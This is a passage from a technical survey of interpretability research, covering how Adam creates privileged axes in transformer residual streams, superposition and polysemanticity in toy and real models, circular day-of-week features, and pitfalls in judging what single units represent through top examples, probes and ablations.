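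The residual stream is different because the blocks read from it and write to it through matrices. Apart from the effect of layer normalization, rotating the stream leaves the model's outputs unchanged if the same rotation is built into every matrix that writes to it and the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it. Layer normalization standardizes the stream before a block reads it. The usual version depends slightly on the axes, both because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and because it gives each coordinate its own learned scale.

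Apart from that, the architecture gives no reason to expect coordinate 1,734 of the stream to mean anything more than a random direction does.

### How Adam gives the residual stream special axes

In real transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream nevertheless stand out. Tim Dettmers reported that in large models certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

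They also wanted a test that didn't depend on a threshold. For this they treated the 1,280 numbers for one token as a sample and computed its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values push the figure up. The coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a bell curve, and so do sums of such directions, so a stream without special axes should score about 3. The model's activations scored far higher. When the researchers rotated the same activations at random, the score fell to almost exactly 3. (The test works in one direction only, because a stream could have special axes and still score 3.)

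Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then looked for the cause by ruling out candidates. They replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all rotated axes alike, and the extreme values remained. They also considered rounding error, since computers store numbers with limited precision and might handle large and small features better in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's matrices hardly changed its performance.

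Their most informative experiment put fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks during training. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so the blocks all worked in one set of axes while the stream carried information in another. A second model used a separate rotation for each read and write. Both models learned as well as the original, so transformers don't need special axes to work well. The stream scored about 3 in both. But in the axes where the blocks worked, the model with one shared rotation had extreme values much like the original's, while the model with separate rotations had only slight ones. The special axes therefore matched the axes of the weights, provided that all the blocks shared them.

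This pointed to Adam, the optimizer that trained the model. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent steps in proportion to (1, 0.1), but Adam's first step is in proportion to (1, 1), because it divides each number by its own size. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.64, 0.78). Adam again steps in proportion to (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes, while ordinary gradient descent makes the same move in both.

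Elhage, Lasenby and Olah called their conclusion provisional because there might be a cause they hadn't thought of. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested it directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. They trained both to the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps without Adam. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 without it.

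This is much stronger evidence than elimination, because the two runs used the same model and data and reached the same loss. But it comes from one very small model, and the two runs differed greatly in length. Caples and Neuhaus don't explain how Adam's separate scaling leads features to line up with coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) suggest that this could happen through the weights that connect each MLP neuron to each coordinate of the stream, which Adam also scales. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it may come to represent what those neurons respond to. They haven't tested this, but they did find a small, consistent advantage for the stream's own axes over rotated ones across 12 language models.

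In models trained with Adam, the axes of the residual stream are not arbitrary, though from the architecture alone one would expect them to be.

### When a network can recover the factors behind its data

In identifiability theory, hidden factors z, such as bass and treble, are assumed to produce the data x through some unknown function, and a network turns x into activations h. The question is under what conditions h must contain the original factors, and in what form.

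Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no amount of unlabelled data can show which factors produced it, if at least two factors vary independently and there is no restriction on how they produce the data. There are infinitely many ways to turn the factors into a new set that has exactly the same distribution, but in which every new factor depends on every old one. Both sets explain the data equally well, yet a representation that matches one set unit by unit must thoroughly mix the other.

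A network with one hidden unit per factor could still mix the factors, as the 45-degree rotation does. If bass and treble follow independent bell curves with the same spread, a plot of many sounds is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. For other distributions, one can reshape each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and reshape the results back to the original distributions.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods designed to give each factor its own unit. They fixed the width at ten units. The random start and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some runs succeeded, but it seemed impossible to identify them without knowing the true factors.

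As Locatello and colleagues stress, success is still possible on real data, which may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. But the theorem implies that any success requires a further assumption about the data or the method.

Labels are one source of extra information. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem about networks that learn to classify. According to an earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the theorem assumes that the factors lie on a sphere and are clustered by class, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the layer has exactly as many units as there are factors. Under these assumptions, the activations are a linear function of the factors.

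This is the equal-numbers case, and the theorem guarantees only that the units recover the factors up to a linear mixture. The network has undone the complicated process that produced the data, but each unit may still respond to both bass and treble. To separate the factors, Klindt and colleagues use sparse coding, the method behind sparse autoencoders. This method also assumes that only a few factors are active at a time.

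Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, found conditions under which the units themselves match the factors. They again assume a classifier with as many units as factors, and labels that depend on all of the factors. Neither the factors nor the activations can be negative. Within each class, the factors follow independent exponential distributions, in which small values are common and large ones rare. Among the solutions that classify equally well, the network must have the one with the smallest average squared activation, with the variance of the activations held fixed. Each unit then carries exactly one factor, up to reordering and positive rescaling.

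The bass and treble example shows how these conditions exclude the rotated units. The unit (b − t)/√2 breaks the first rule because it would be negative whenever there was more treble than bass. The unit (b + t)/√2 is never negative, but it is excluded because its average squared activation is too high. If bass and treble are independent and exponential with a mean of 1, this mixed unit and a unit for bass alone both have a variance of 1, but the average squared activation is 3 for the mixed unit and 2 for the bass unit.

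Zhou and Klindt simulated networks with and without a ReLU at the end, using either exponential factors or factors on a sphere. They ran each of the four combinations from ten random starts. All four recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only the networks with both exponential factors and a ReLU learned to give each factor its own unit. They did so slowly, although weight decay sped it up.

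These results explain how a network could end up with one factor per unit even if no one designed it to. They also show that having equal numbers of units and factors is not enough. The two conditions that ended in a ReLU had the same widths, and the distribution of the factors determined whether each unit ended up with one factor.

### Neurons that two networks must share

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) asks when two networks that solve the same task must have matching neurons. Yamins and Nayebi were interested in why artificial networks resemble brains, but their theorem also shows how much a nonlinear function can determine.

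If two networks agree up to a linear map just before the nonlinear function in two consecutive layers, and the first network uses every neuron in the earlier layer, then each of those neurons has a counterpart in the other network that differs at most in scale. For ReLU, using every neuron means that the task's inputs fall on both sides of each neuron's bend and that its outgoing weights aren't all zero. The counterparts must exist because each ReLU leaves a crease in the layer's output, along the line where the neuron switches on. A linear map can stretch or tilt the output, but it can't remove the crease or move it to different inputs. With bass and treble each ranging above and below zero, the original units have creases at b = 0 and t = 0, while the rotated ones have them at b = t and b = −t.

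If the network doesn't use all its neurons, the theorem guarantees a smaller share of matches. That share is at least m/d, where d is the width and m is the fewest used neurons that can solve the task, so adding spare neurons weakens the guarantee. For a task that requires 300 used neurons, a layer of 400 would have at least 75% of its neurons in common with the other network.

No linear map turns a + b into a − b, so the two XOR solutions don't meet the theorem's starting assumption and aren't a counterexample to it. The theorem excludes rotated copies of the same solution, but not solutions that work differently. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a second theorem, for networks in which no unit is redundant. If two such networks agree up to a linear map at a late layer, then, except for rare choices of weights, their neurons must match in the earlier layers too. They leave for future work whether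 real networks come close enough to this ideal and whether training avoids the exceptional weights.

In transformers, the first theorem applies to the MLP and attention blocks but not to the residual stream, as the rotation argument suggests. Any special axes in the stream must therefore come from something else, such as the Adam optimizer.

### Special axes without separate meanings

The evidence about Adam and the theorem about matching neurons both concern whether an axis is privileged. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a privileged axis doesn't have to be monosemantic, so it may not stand for a single aspect of the problem. A coordinate with values 20 times as large as the rest is easy to find, but we can't tell from its size what it represents. Caples and Neuhaus mention only early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders line up with such coordinates. The theorem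 requires only that the two networks' neurons match each other, so a neuron that responds to a mixture of aspects can appear in both.

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars comes after a ReLU, as the curve detectors do, so its axis is as privileged as theirs.

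## How many features a layer can hold

A neuron may respond to both cats and cars because the network represents more features than it has neurons. This may also happen by chance, since two features can end up on the same neuron during training even when other neurons are unused. Researchers have produced both effects in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, but the evidence in large language models is less direct.

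### Five features in two units

Elhage and colleagues designed the main network in *Toy Models of Superposition* to find out when a layer takes on more features than it has units. The network receives a list x of n feature values and has to reproduce it after passing it through m hidden units, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer, and multiplying h by Wᵀ measures it along those directions. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap between the directions of features i and j, which is 0 when they are at right angles. Because the hidden units have no nonlinear function, rotating all the directions together doesn't change the output, so the experiment concerns directions rather than neurons.

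The features are synthetic. Each one is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all inputs and features, and the importance Iᵢ sets how much a mistake on feature i costs.

A network with two hidden units and five features of different importance represented more features as sparsity increased. When every feature was active on every input, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it represented all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon. The layer's width and the number of available features were the same in each case, so those two numbers alone are not enough to predict how many features the layer would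 represent.

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, the overlaps are cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the five readings are

WᵀWx = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

Two absent features appear slightly present. A bias of −0.309 brings those two readings down to zero, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0). Two hidden numbers are enough here to pick out the right feature from five, but its strength comes out too low. Making every direction about 1.2 times as long, and increasing the bias in proportion to the readings, would correct this for a feature at full strength, but one at half strength would still come out as only 0.28.

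Trouble starts when two features are active together.

| Active features | Readings WᵀWx | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Two neighbouring features raise each other's readings to 1.31, a figure that *Math for AI safety* (2026) also gives, and here the bias happens to cancel the excess exactly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the output misses both and contains feature 2 instead. Different outgoing weights can't fix this. The hidden activations are exactly those of feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, so nothing later in the network can distinguish the two inputs. Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way.

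This matters less when features are rarely active together. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on only 8% of inputs, compared with 26% at 80% sparsity and 100% with no sparsity.

### Why rare features can share

The ReLU on the output makes the sharing worthwhile. Without it, Elhage and colleagues explain, the error behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second runs over pairs of different features and measures interference, the false readings that overlapping directions cause. Without the ReLU, positive and negative overlaps of the same size add equally to the loss, and representing more features than there are units never lowers it. With the ReLU, and with only feature i active at full strength, the interference term becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add nothing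 to the loss, and a negative bias can stop small positive ones from adding to it as well.

The smallest case has two features and one unit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, let each feature be 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The unit's value, h, is the first feature minus the second, and the network outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These outputs are wrong only when both features are 1 and cancel each other, which gives an average squared error of 2p². If the unit holds only the first feature and the network always outputs 0 for the second, the average error is p, so sharing the unit is better whenever p is below one half. If the network instead outputs the second feature's average value, the error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below one third.

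In the same example, the best possible linear reading of h captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear test of a layer can therefore detect a feature only weakly even when the feature is present and recoverable.

In the toy models, the change from ignoring a feature to sharing a direction, or from sharing to a direction of its own, tends to be abrupt. Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

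Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature's overlap with itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of units. The total can never exceed the number of units.

Scherlis and colleagues used a simpler error measure than Elhage and colleagues and worked out the best way to allocate dimensions to features. The most important features get a full dimension each and the least important get none. Features in between may share dimensions, depending on kurtosis, the measure also used to find special axes in the residual stream. If the features' kurtosis is above 3, as it usually is for rare features, some of them share. Below 3, each feature gets either a full dimension or none.

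The neat shapes may not carry over to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues thought some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably specific to their toy model. Even if it was, each of the two units in the pentagon arrangement responds to at least four of the five features, however the pentagon is rotated.

### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

Features in the pentagon interfere severely because they share only two dimensions. A wide layer has far more room. It can have only as many directions at exact right angles to each other as it has units, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with its width.

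The overlap between two random directions is a sum of many small products, about half positive and half negative, which mostly cancel. In d dimensions the typical overlap is about 1/√d, and the chance that it exceeds some limit ε in size is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). Multiplying this chance by the number of pairs shows that there must be a collection of about exp(dε²/4) directions in which no overlap exceeds ε in size.

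| Dimensions | Largest overlap allowed | Directions that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.1 (84 degrees) | 28,000 |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (84 degrees) | 780 million |
| 4,096 | 0.2 (78 degrees) | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

These figures overstate how many features a layer can use, because overlaps add up when many features are active. Suppose 40 other features are active in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. If their overlaps with the feature of interest have random signs and the typical size of 1/64, they mostly cancel and shift its reading by about 0.1. If all 40 overlaps are 0.1 and have the same sign, they shift it by 4, which is four times the reading that a feature of strength 1 would produce by itself.

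*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore separates representing features from being able to read them back with a linear map. It finds that a layer can do both for exponentially many features, provided that few are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that must work for every combination needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, so doubling that number roughly quadruples the width. Doubling the number of available features, with the same number active, adds comparatively little width. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a width roughly proportional to the number of active features, but a neuron in the next layer can't run such a search because it starts with a weighted sum.

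A layer usually has to compute new features as well as store old ones, which lowers the limit. Shi and colleagues review a theorem by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that take on-off features as input and output whether particular pairs, such as "red" and "circle", are both on. The weights have to specify which pairs to report, and a layer of width m has only about m² weights. If the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, a network that can be set up for any such list of pairs can handle at most about m²/log m outputs. That is far fewer than the exponential number of features it could store, but more than one per neuron.

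Training does not necessarily find such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported a lower error than a network could reach by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, and they inferred that the neurons were computing more than 50 functions. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the task had accidentally mixed the features and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

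Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on a clean version of the task. When they penalised the square of each error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they penalised the fourth power, which gives large errors more weight, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. Changing the exponent therefore changed how the features were spread across neurons, even though the width and the task stayed the same.

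### Features that share a neuron by chance

Features can share units even when there are more units than features. Suppose each of k features is assigned at random to one of n units. Any two features share a unit with probability 1/n, and there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that share a unit is k(k − 1)/(2n). With 256 features and 4,096 units, this is about 8, even though there are 16 units for every feature.

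In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues explain why training may not separate such pairs. Their network resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has no biases and receives only one feature at a time, and its training also penalises the total size of the hidden activations. Random starting weights make each feature a little stronger on one unit than on the others. Training then increases a feature's weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Large weights grow and small ones disappear, until each feature depends on a single unit.

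If two features feed into the same unit with the same sign, each one activates the other's output, and training removes at least one of them from the unit to reduce the resulting error. If their signs are opposite, the unit is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the ReLU on the output separates them. This causes no error, so training does not change it.

About half of the collisions have opposite signs, so Lecomte and colleagues predicted roughly k²/4n polysemantic neurons for k features in a layer of n neurons. For 256 features, this means four polysemantic neurons in a layer of 4,096 and 64 in a layer of 256, even though the smaller layer also has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Their experiments, at widths from 256 to 4,096, followed this trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. By this formula, a layer needs more than about 16,000 neurons for the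 expected number of polysemantic neurons to fall below one with 256 features.

The result depends heavily on features never occurring together, since a unit can't be positive and negative at once. A commenter on the report predicted that shared neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features sometimes coincided. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but they think most unrelated features rarely coincide. They also acknowledge that their penalty is not very common in practice. The published version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, identifies noise in the neurons as another possible cause of shared neurons.

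### Superposition and polysemanticity

Superposition concerns how many features a whole layer represents, whereas polysemanticity concerns what one unit responds to. Polysemantic units can easily occur without superposition, as the rotated bass and treble units show. The shared neurons that Lecomte and colleagues describe also occur in layers that have thousands more units than they need.

Superposition does not always make units polysemantic. If a layer represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must respond to several features, because every feature needs a nonzero weight somewhere, though other units can still be monosemantic. In the toy models, the most important features had their own dimensions at moderate sparsity, while less important ones shared. The features on a shared unit may also be related. If two units represent "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" with three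 directions 120 degrees apart, the layer is in superposition, but neither unit is polysemantic, because both respond only to days of the week.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars doesn't show whether the layer is short of dimensions. Shi and colleagues list rotation, effects of noise during training and a shortage of dimensions as competing explanations for such neurons, and report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

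### Days of the week on a circle

Both ideas assume that one can count features, but some are hard to count. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They called a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, they are two separate features. A set of dog breeds with one direction per breed also splits, because each dog is one breed or another.

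They grouped similar SAE directions from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored how well each met this definition. The clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles by giving them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in it with an average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. (GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean being able to calculate with it.)

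Suppose a layer has more units than it needs, and two of them line up with the circle. Counting Monday as day 0, day a has the activations (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7). Tuesday is then (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is (0.62, −0.78), so the first unit has the same activation for both. Rotating the circle would only change which days are hard to tell apart from one unit's activation. The day of the week is a single, easily named aspect of the problem, but neither unit represents it alone, and adding more units wouldn't change that as long as the network uses a circle.

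Engels and colleagues also saw signs that the circle is continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lies a little closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they mean much. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

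Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations in the gaps between them either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They tested only this ring, and days are discrete, so a continuous concept like colour might give a different result.

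If they are right, the days look more like the toy model's pentagon, and seven features can share two dimensions because a word names only one day. Nothing would arrange independent features in calendar order, but Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which correlated features form cycles. The circle can then count as one aspect, two dimensions or seven features, and the number of units to expect depends on which of these we count.

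### Superposition in real models

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to research on embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. In one such study, which Shi and colleagues summarise, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) showed that the embedding of a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each sense. They recovered these vectors by sparse coding.

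Some of the most direct evidence from current language models comes from the output layer, where the model must choose among many more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates. If each token counts as a feature, the features' directions must overlap. Liu and colleagues, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), asked whether this overlap could explain why wider models make smaller errors. Squared overlaps between random directions average 1/m in a layer of width m, so errors due to interference should fall in proportion to 1/m. In open models, the error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to that prediction. This supports superposition at the output, but the analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where one would look for features such as "legal citation".

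Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, provide a less direct test. If directions overlap, many small changes can add up to a large false reading. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In another toy model, by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), the directions became perpendicular once the layer had as many units as there were classes, and all 1,000 attacks then failed. Shi and colleagues find the evidence for a link between superposition and vulnerability in real image classifiers suggestive but inconclusive.

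Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce long lists of interpretable directions, but a long list that scores well on common tests is weak evidence that the network itself represents that many features. Researchers choose how long the lists are. Shi and colleagues also report a finding by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests. Barez and colleagues consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact, although some SAE features influence what models do.

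There may also be less polysemanticity to explain than researchers thought. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined words with several senses, such as "bank". A neuron that responds to both river banks and banks that lend money looks polysemantic, but it may just be responding to the word. For neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. In SAEs for GPT-2, 18–32% of active features in each layer also failed to separate a word's senses. An SAE with four times as many entries did no better, so a shortage of entries is probably not the cause.

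## What it takes for a unit to correspond to a feature

The claim that a neuron stands for river banks could be wrong in several ways. The neuron may respond to the word "bank" in any sense, it may be inactive for most river banks, or later layers may not use it. Any claim that a unit means X has to be split into several smaller claims before anyone can test it.

### From a label to claims that can fail

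Freiesleben gives two criteria for a part of a network to represent a concept, much like those Barez and colleagues set for a feature. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at sums it could do before. He expects real cases to meet the criteria only approximately, so each criterion needs a numerical measure of how well it is met.

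The criteria alone are too easy to meet. A unit that is always active is active whenever a concept is present, so a unit that corresponds to the concept should also be inactive when the concept is absent. The match should hold over the whole range of activations, not just the strongest ones, because later layers receive the weak ones too. It should also hold on data not used to find the unit.

Three measures cover most of this:

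precision = inputs that activate the unit and show the concept / all inputs that activate the unit

recall = inputs that activate the unit and show the concept / all inputs that show the concept

ablation effect = performance with the unit − performance without it

A unit with low precision also responds to things other than the concept, and one with low recall misses many cases of it. The effect of ablating the unit should be measured separately on inputs that show the concept and on those that don't. If the unit does what its label suggests, the effect will be large on the first group and small on the second.

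### A unit whose 20 strongest inputs all agree

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 sentences, 500 of them French, through a model and records one unit's activation.

| Activation | Average in this band | French sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 5 | 80 | 120 |
| Above 0 but below 4 | 2 | 100 | 680 |
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 8,700 |

Only 200 of the 1,000 sentences that activate this unit are French, so its precision for French is 20%. It activates on 200 of the 500 French sentences, so its recall is 40%. If French and other sentences have the same average activation within each band, French sentences contribute 780 of the total activation of 2,740, or 28%. The 20 strongest inputs are all French, so anyone who read only those would call this a French unit, but they contribute less than 7% of the total.

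The label still fits the unit poorly if we change the threshold for "active". A threshold of 8 raises precision to 100% but lowers recall to 4%, while a threshold of 4 gives 45% precision and 20% recall.

The unit has something to do with French, since it is active for 40% of French sentences and about 8% of others. Perhaps it responds to accented letters, or to names of places in France. Sentences that activate it moderately would be the best place to look for a better description, but a list of top examples leaves them out.

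### Images made to excite a unit

A researcher can also create an input that excites a unit rather than search for one. The method starts with a random image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the unit's activation. Feucht and Bau trace it to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009. Olah and colleagues used this kind of optimization to produce the images of curves they presented as evidence for curve detectors.

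Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes images optimized to activate a unit the way it processes photographs. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. If an image optimized for the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of activations on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimized images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

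Even a perfect optimized image shows only where a unit's activation peaks and reveals little about the rest of its range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee being able to predict whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, because another function always exists with the same two extremes and very different behaviour in between. This doesn't show that optimized images usually mislead, but Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore rather than to confirm.

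The images also vary from run to run. Freiesleben reproduces three that Olah and colleagues made for a single unit, using slightly different starting points and objectives. People may see cats' heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees in them.

### Top examples from one dataset

Real inputs avoid the problem of unnatural images, but a collection of them may cover only a narrow range. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated unit 221 most were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about events and began with dates. In novels, the top sentences were about people pulling things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie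 out of pockets and coats.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a unit most strongly or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units and 14% of the random ones. Across four datasets, however, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

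They explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and sentences that lie close together tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along almost any direction within one dataset will therefore be similar, whether or not the direction means anything in other datasets. Random directions produced patterns in 82% of sets, about as often as single units did. The units in this study are entries of the final layer's output, not MLP neurons, so the rotation argument gives little reason to expect them to do better than random directions. A readable list of top examples is thus poor evidence that a unit is special, although the comparison covered only 25 units and 33 random directions.

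The obvious remedy is to use varied data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its prompts from The Pile, which combines many smaller text datasets, and found that every set of top prompts came from at least two of them. Two datasets is not much variety, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activates most strongly in only one kind of text.

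### Information that the model does not use

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the units most useful to a probe with the units the model itself uses.

Antverg and Belinkov worked mostly with a multilingual version of BERT and ranked the 768 units of a layer by their importance for properties such as gender, number and tense. One ranking came from a probe that added the most informative unit at each step. Another compared the units' average activations without a probe, for example between masculine and feminine words. The researchers judged each ranking by how well a probe could predict the property from the top units alone, and by whether changing those units changed the word the model produced.

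The step-by-step ranking was the best at picking small sets of units for a probe, but it was generally poor at picking units that affected the model's output. The ranking by averages was the best at finding those units, though it usually did worse with probes. The two kinds of unit overlap, so a probe is still a reasonable way to find candidates. But a probe's accuracy can be misleading even as a measure of the information in the units. In some cases, one type of probe did better with randomly chosen units than another type did with the units that should have suited it best, partly because the first probe had memorized individual words.

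Antverg and Belinkov also found that the effect of changing units depended greatly on how they were changed. Setting about 400 of the 768 units in an early layer to zero usually had no effect on the output. For Spanish gender, setting the 50 top-ranked units to zero made only 1% of the model's words wrong, and none of the errors was a change of gender. But moving the same 50 units towards their average for the other gender made 49% of the words wrong, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender.

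So an ablation can suggest that units don't matter when another intervention shows that they can. But the successful intervention moved the top-ranked unit by eight times the difference between the two averages, which probably took it well outside its normal range. The result shows that later layers respond to these units, but not how much the model normally depends on them to handle gender.

### Units with copies

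An ablation can miss a unit's role when another unit does the same job. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 when a sentence is French and 0 otherwise, and a later layer switches to French vocabulary when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit alone leaves a sum of 1 on French sentences, so the layer still switches, but removing both stops the switch. Each unit therefore has an ablation effect of zero, even though it detects French with perfect precision and recall and the network uses it.

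A small effect from ablating a unit is therefore weak evidence against the unit's label. The evidence is stronger if removing the unit together with its likely copies also has no effect.

The choice of replacement value matters too. Zero may be an unusual activation for a unit, which is a reason to use its average instead. But in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that replacing activations with their averages damaged their image networks more than replacing them with zero. Those units came after a ReLU, so zero was probably an ordinary value for many of them.

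### Do class-selective units matter?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers on image classifiers disagreed about whether units that favour one class of image are important to the network. Morcos and colleagues measured this preference with an index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

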